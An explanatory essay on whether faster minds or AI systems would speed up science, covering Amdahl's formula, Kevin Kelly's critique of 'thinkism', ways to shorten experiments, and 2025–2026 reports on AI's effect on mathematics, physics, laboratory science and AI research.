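*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour choosing food. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but choosing food still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only two and a half times as fast.

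### Amdahl's formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about computers. Extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side, so the other parts soon take up most of the time. The usual formula for this also works for research:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent thinking, and *k* is how many times faster the minds become. Suppose a project takes ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting. If minds run 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to about three days, but the year of waiting remains, so progress is only about 10 times faster. If thinking took up 99% of the time, progress would be about 91 times faster.

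| Share of time spent thinking | Minds 10 times faster | Minds 1,000 times faster | Minds 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of time spent thinking. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the limit is 10. In that case, the society that hoped to increase its knowledge tenfold in 10 years would need about 1,000 years. A society that needed a million years to learn how to deflect an asteroid would still need at least 100,000 years, however fast its members thought.

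Progress would slow down in the researchers' subjective time. The ten-year project would take them nine subjective years of thinking and 1,000 of waiting. They could run slowly or switch themselves off while waiting, but this would only save computing power.

Nobody knows what *p* is for science as a whole, and it can change. Researchers often run an experiment because it is quicker or cheaper than working out the answer. If thinking became 1,000 times faster, they would work out more answers by reasoning and run fewer experiments. Amdahl's formula leaves out this shift because it assumes a fixed list of tasks.

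### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he quotes a prediction about the first AI more intelligent than people. Within hours, the AI would work out how to design proteins. It would email orders to laboratories and, two days later, receive the parts of a tiny machine that could build better machines.

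Kelly replies that the AI would lack the data it needed. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because the data aren't good enough. More experiments would help, but they can't go faster than the cells' metabolism. Kelly adds that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

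The claim about physicists is too strong. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle from theory and existing knowledge, but nobody could confirm that it existed until 2012. The European laboratory CERN first had to build the Large Hadron Collider, which it approved in 1994 and finished in 2008. Faster minds might have designed the collider sooner, but they would still have had to build it.

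Simulation can avoid some of these waits, though people still have to check it against the real thing. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. This is often harmless. Astronomers can quickly calculate the date of an eclipse centuries from now without modelling every rock on the Moon. Leaving out details is riskier when simulating a living cell, because biologists don't yet know which ones matter.

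Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would. He and his critics disagree about how much of the waiting the AI could avoid.

### Thinking instead of testing

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experiments: running them faster, getting more out of each one, running many at once and choosing more useful ones. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds that researchers can sometimes find the answer in data they already have.

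Careful thought can greatly reduce the time spent waiting for test results. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and each test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 days on average. If a laboratory instead mixes half the remaining samples each day and tests the mixture, each result rules out half of them, and the laboratory finds the infected sample in 10 days.

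It can even finish in one day. The staff label each sample with a different ten-digit code of zeros and ones. They prepare ten mixtures. The first contains blood from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If they test all ten mixtures at once and write 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative one, they get the code of the infected sample. Human-level minds are enough for this, since the economist Robert Dorfman proposed testing mixed blood samples in 1943. But no amount of thought can get the answer in less than a day, because a single test takes that long.

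The supplement's main example of learning from old data is Einstein's general theory of relativity. During a 1919 eclipse, astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight, and their result matched the theory. The supplement says this test took eight years to arrive but didn't delay any real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right.

The history supports this better than the supplement suggests. In 1911, Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He found the mistake by thinking, when he completed his theory in 1915, before any eclipse could expose it. The completed theory also explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit, known since 1859, but only because astronomers had already spent many decades measuring the planet's position. A fast society could use up the existing data quickly and would then have to wait for more.

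*Think Twice* also describes inventions that came long after people had what they needed to make them. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight with people on board was in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a device with about 30 bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Nobody built anything as complex for more than 1,400 years. Such delays suggest that people lacked ideas, not experiments, although inventions look easier in hindsight. They don't show whether the missing ideas required better minds or just more people working on the problem.

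The Second World War shows how much progress can accelerate without better minds. Radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers became practical within about six years. *Think Twice* guesses that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war, and attributes this to more money, more scientists, harder work and closer contact between talented people. Work on some of these technologies had started in the 1930s, so the guess may be too high.

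| Way to reduce waiting | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Learn more from existing data | Mercury's orbit | Time to think, and perhaps better minds if the explanation needs a new idea |
| Choose better experiments | Mixed blood samples | Time to think, once someone has listed the possible answers |
| Run experiments side by side | Robots that test thousands of chemicals | Equipment and materials |
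| Use a quicker substitute | Flies instead of people in studies of ageing | Time to think, and slower tests to check the substitute |
| Build faster instruments | Machines that read DNA | Time to think and time to build |
| Prepare for several answers | A satellite whose clock works whether or not a theory is right | Time to think and extra materials |

A society whose cognitive ability stayed fixed could use every method in the table. Better minds would have the largest advantage with the first two, where the hard part is thinking of the right explanation or question. *Think Twice* suggests that a better mind might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one does from 1,000, but gives no evidence for that ratio.

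Quick substitutes can also mislead people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989, a trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die. Thinking harder might have made doctors more suspicious, but they needed the trial to be sure.

Faster instruments have probably saved the most time. According to the supplement, the Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, and improved equipment did most of the work in the final two years. That saving was modest, but engineers with ordinary human brains have since made reading a genome thousands of times faster than it was in the original project. Laboratories can now read a person's genome in less than a day, although they have the first genome as a guide.

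Savings of this kind change the calculation a great deal. If researchers also make the waiting *m* times shorter, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) ÷ *m* + *p* ÷ *k*)

If research is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, and minds run 1,000 times faster, cutting the waiting to a tenth raises the overall speed-up from about 10 to about 92. Making the minds another thousand times faster instead would add almost nothing. A fast society would therefore do best to put most of its thought into shortening its experiments, and each year of waiting would give it 1,000 subjective years to plan the next experiment. But building the instruments for shorter experiments would also take time, and some waits are hard to shorten. A trial to find out whether a treatment keeps people healthy for 20 years takes 20 years, unless doctors trust a substitute measure.

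### When the experiments run on computers

AI research can face these delays too, even though its experiments run on computers. An experiment can still take weeks, and the supply of computers is limited. In a virtual society, the researchers' own minds would also use computing power that could otherwise go to experiments.

The more easily thinking can replace computing power, the less a shortage of computing power would hold back such research. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage, but if it is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping unless computing power grows too. The table shows how much faster research becomes when computing power stays fixed, assuming that thinking and computing power matter equally at the start.

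| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

The column for σ = 0.5 matches Amdahl's formula when thinking takes up half the time. The other two columns describe research in which people can change their methods and get by with fewer or smaller experiments.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from a decade of data on four AI companies and got contradictory answers. When they compared the number of researchers with total computing power for research, σ was about 2.6. But the largest AI models had grown enormously over that decade, so each full-size experiment needed far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, σ was close to zero, which means that extra thinking hardly helps without more computing power. Four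 companies provide too little data to tell which estimate is right. That depends on whether researchers can test their ideas on small models and trust the results to hold for large ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the record can't be attributed to the agents alone. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

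OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it includes a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The survey was hypothetical, but it suggests that computing power and thinking are both scarce. Researchers would trade no computing power for agents if it were the only bottleneck, and would probably give up far more if thinking were.

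### What AI has sped up so far

Since 2025 AI has greatly increased the thinking available to some sciences, while most of their laboratories have changed much less. If the bottleneck argument is right, mathematics should have gained the most, because mathematicians only have to wait for a computer to check a formal proof. Mathematics has in fact gained the most. In November 2026 the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release. OpenAI has also announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

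There have been similar advances in theoretical physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to calculate how particles scatter in a simplified theory that physicists use for practice. The calculation had to include nine loops, and each extra loop is a finer correction that takes much more calculation. Von Hippel, who used to work in this field, chose the problem because physicists knew in principle how to solve it but the work seemed too demanding. Claude solved it within about a month. It didn't need data from a collider, because the answer has to match the theory and not a measurement.

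Laboratory sciences have gained less. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's AI, Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

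In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Peter Hall reports that 44% of surveyed scientists thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The survey recorded opinions rather than measuring bottlenecks, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

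Checking takes time in every field, but the work differs. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share. A mathematician can check a result by reviewing a proof, but a biologist may have to run the experiment that the AI was supposed to help with. Better predictions therefore reduce the number of experiments but don't replace the last one.

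Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) used about 207,000 research sessions with Claude to estimate how much AI could speed up different fields. According to a Chinese summary, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), AI could take over 27 to 52% of researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38%, if scientists made full use of what it can already do. Output would then double in statistics and computer science, which is about what Amdahl's formula predicts if AI takes over half of the hours. By the same formula, taking over 38% would make research 1.6 times as fast.

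Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that gains could eventually be 16-fold, but that laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry. The 16-fold figure is a scenario, not a count of discoveries. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they find hardest, so the sessions are better evidence about easy tasks than hard ones.

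*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar concentration in more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Almost all the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. But faster reading and writing alone may not do that if the other essential tasks take as long as before.

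Progress is uneven even in AI research, where nearly all the work happens on computers. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may have come from researchers giving the agents different tasks. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. While such gaps remain, people have to do the tasks that agents fail at, and the speed of that work limits the speed of the research.

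### Why AI is a poor stand-in for fast human minds

These results don't show how much a society of fast human-level minds would achieve, because AI systems differ from humans in more than speed. They have read far more than any person could, and many copies can work on one problem at once. If an AI proves a famous theorem, it may have thought faster than mathematicians, searched more widely or had better ideas.

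*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) gives an example of such a difference. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist, describes how his work with Claude improved when he stopped giving it problems that suited people and let it find problems that suited it. Claude was good at exact calculations and found similar ones in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Few human researchers know enough about so many fields to see those connections. But many of Claude's results were correct but uninteresting, and Schwartz needed experts from each field to direct it towards questions that mattered. A sped-up physicist would have had narrower knowledge but better judgement about what was worth doing.

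Evidence from AI could lead us to overestimate or underestimate what a fast human society could do. A better test would be to run the same human-level system at several speeds, with the same laboratory and questions, and compare how much it discovers at each speed. Nobody has done this for science as a whole.

The evidence about bottlenecks is more useful, because many delays don't depend on who is doing the research. A cell culture grows no faster for an AI than for an emulated biologist. If an AI with superhuman knowledge has to wait for the laboratory, so would a human who thinks faster, and probably more often, since the AI may need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion.

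### From mathematics to medicine

Fields differ in how people find out whether an idea is right. The table starts with fields where the pace depends on how fast people think and ends with those where it depends on how fast things happen in the outside world.

| Field | How people test an idea | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | A computer checks the proof | Thinking |
| Theoretical physics, statistics | Calculation | Thinking, and sometimes computing power |
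| AI research | Training and testing models | Thinking and computing power |
| Chemistry, cell biology | Laboratory tests that take hours to weeks | The number and speed of laboratories |
| Particle physics, astronomy | Large instruments | Construction, and waiting for rare events |
| Ecology, medicine, the study of ageing | Observing living things, often for years | Growth, illness and length of life |

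Mathematics comes first because a virtual society could do all of it, including finding mistakes, inside a simulation. Chemistry and cell biology are in the middle because each test is fairly short and robots can run thousands at once. A society could speed up these fields a great deal by building more laboratories, but it would need materials and energy outside the computer.

Parallel work helps less with the steps at the bottom of the table. If ecologists want to know how a forest recovers from a fire over 50 years, studying 100 forests gives them a more reliable answer but not an earlier one. They can study forests that burned at different times, which is another way of learning from existing data. That doesn't work for anything new, such as a drug that nobody has taken.

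Astronomers can also have to wait a long time for an event they can't cause. In 1987 they saw a star explode in a small neighbouring galaxy, the closest such explosion seen since 1604. Better telescopes help them find explosions much farther away, but don't make nearby ones more frequent.

A field can move up the table once it has enough data. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold learned to predict most shapes in minutes or hours, often about as accurately as an experiment. It was trained on roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over the previous half-century. Faster thinking could not have replaced those measurements, and biologists still have to test what a protein does in a living cell.

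Faster thinking can also become less useful to a field over time. As the easier experiments run out, the remaining ones may need larger machines or longer trials. This is one possible cause of falling research productivity, and faster thinking would do little about it. A fast-thinking society would also answer questions that need only thought sooner than others, so a growing share of its open questions would require waiting.

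Most practical goals depend on several fields, and the slowest field sets the minimum time needed to reach them. Suppose a new treatment needs five years of theory followed by ten years of trials. Minds 1,000 times faster would finish the theory in about two days, but the trials would take just as long, so patients would still wait about ten years.
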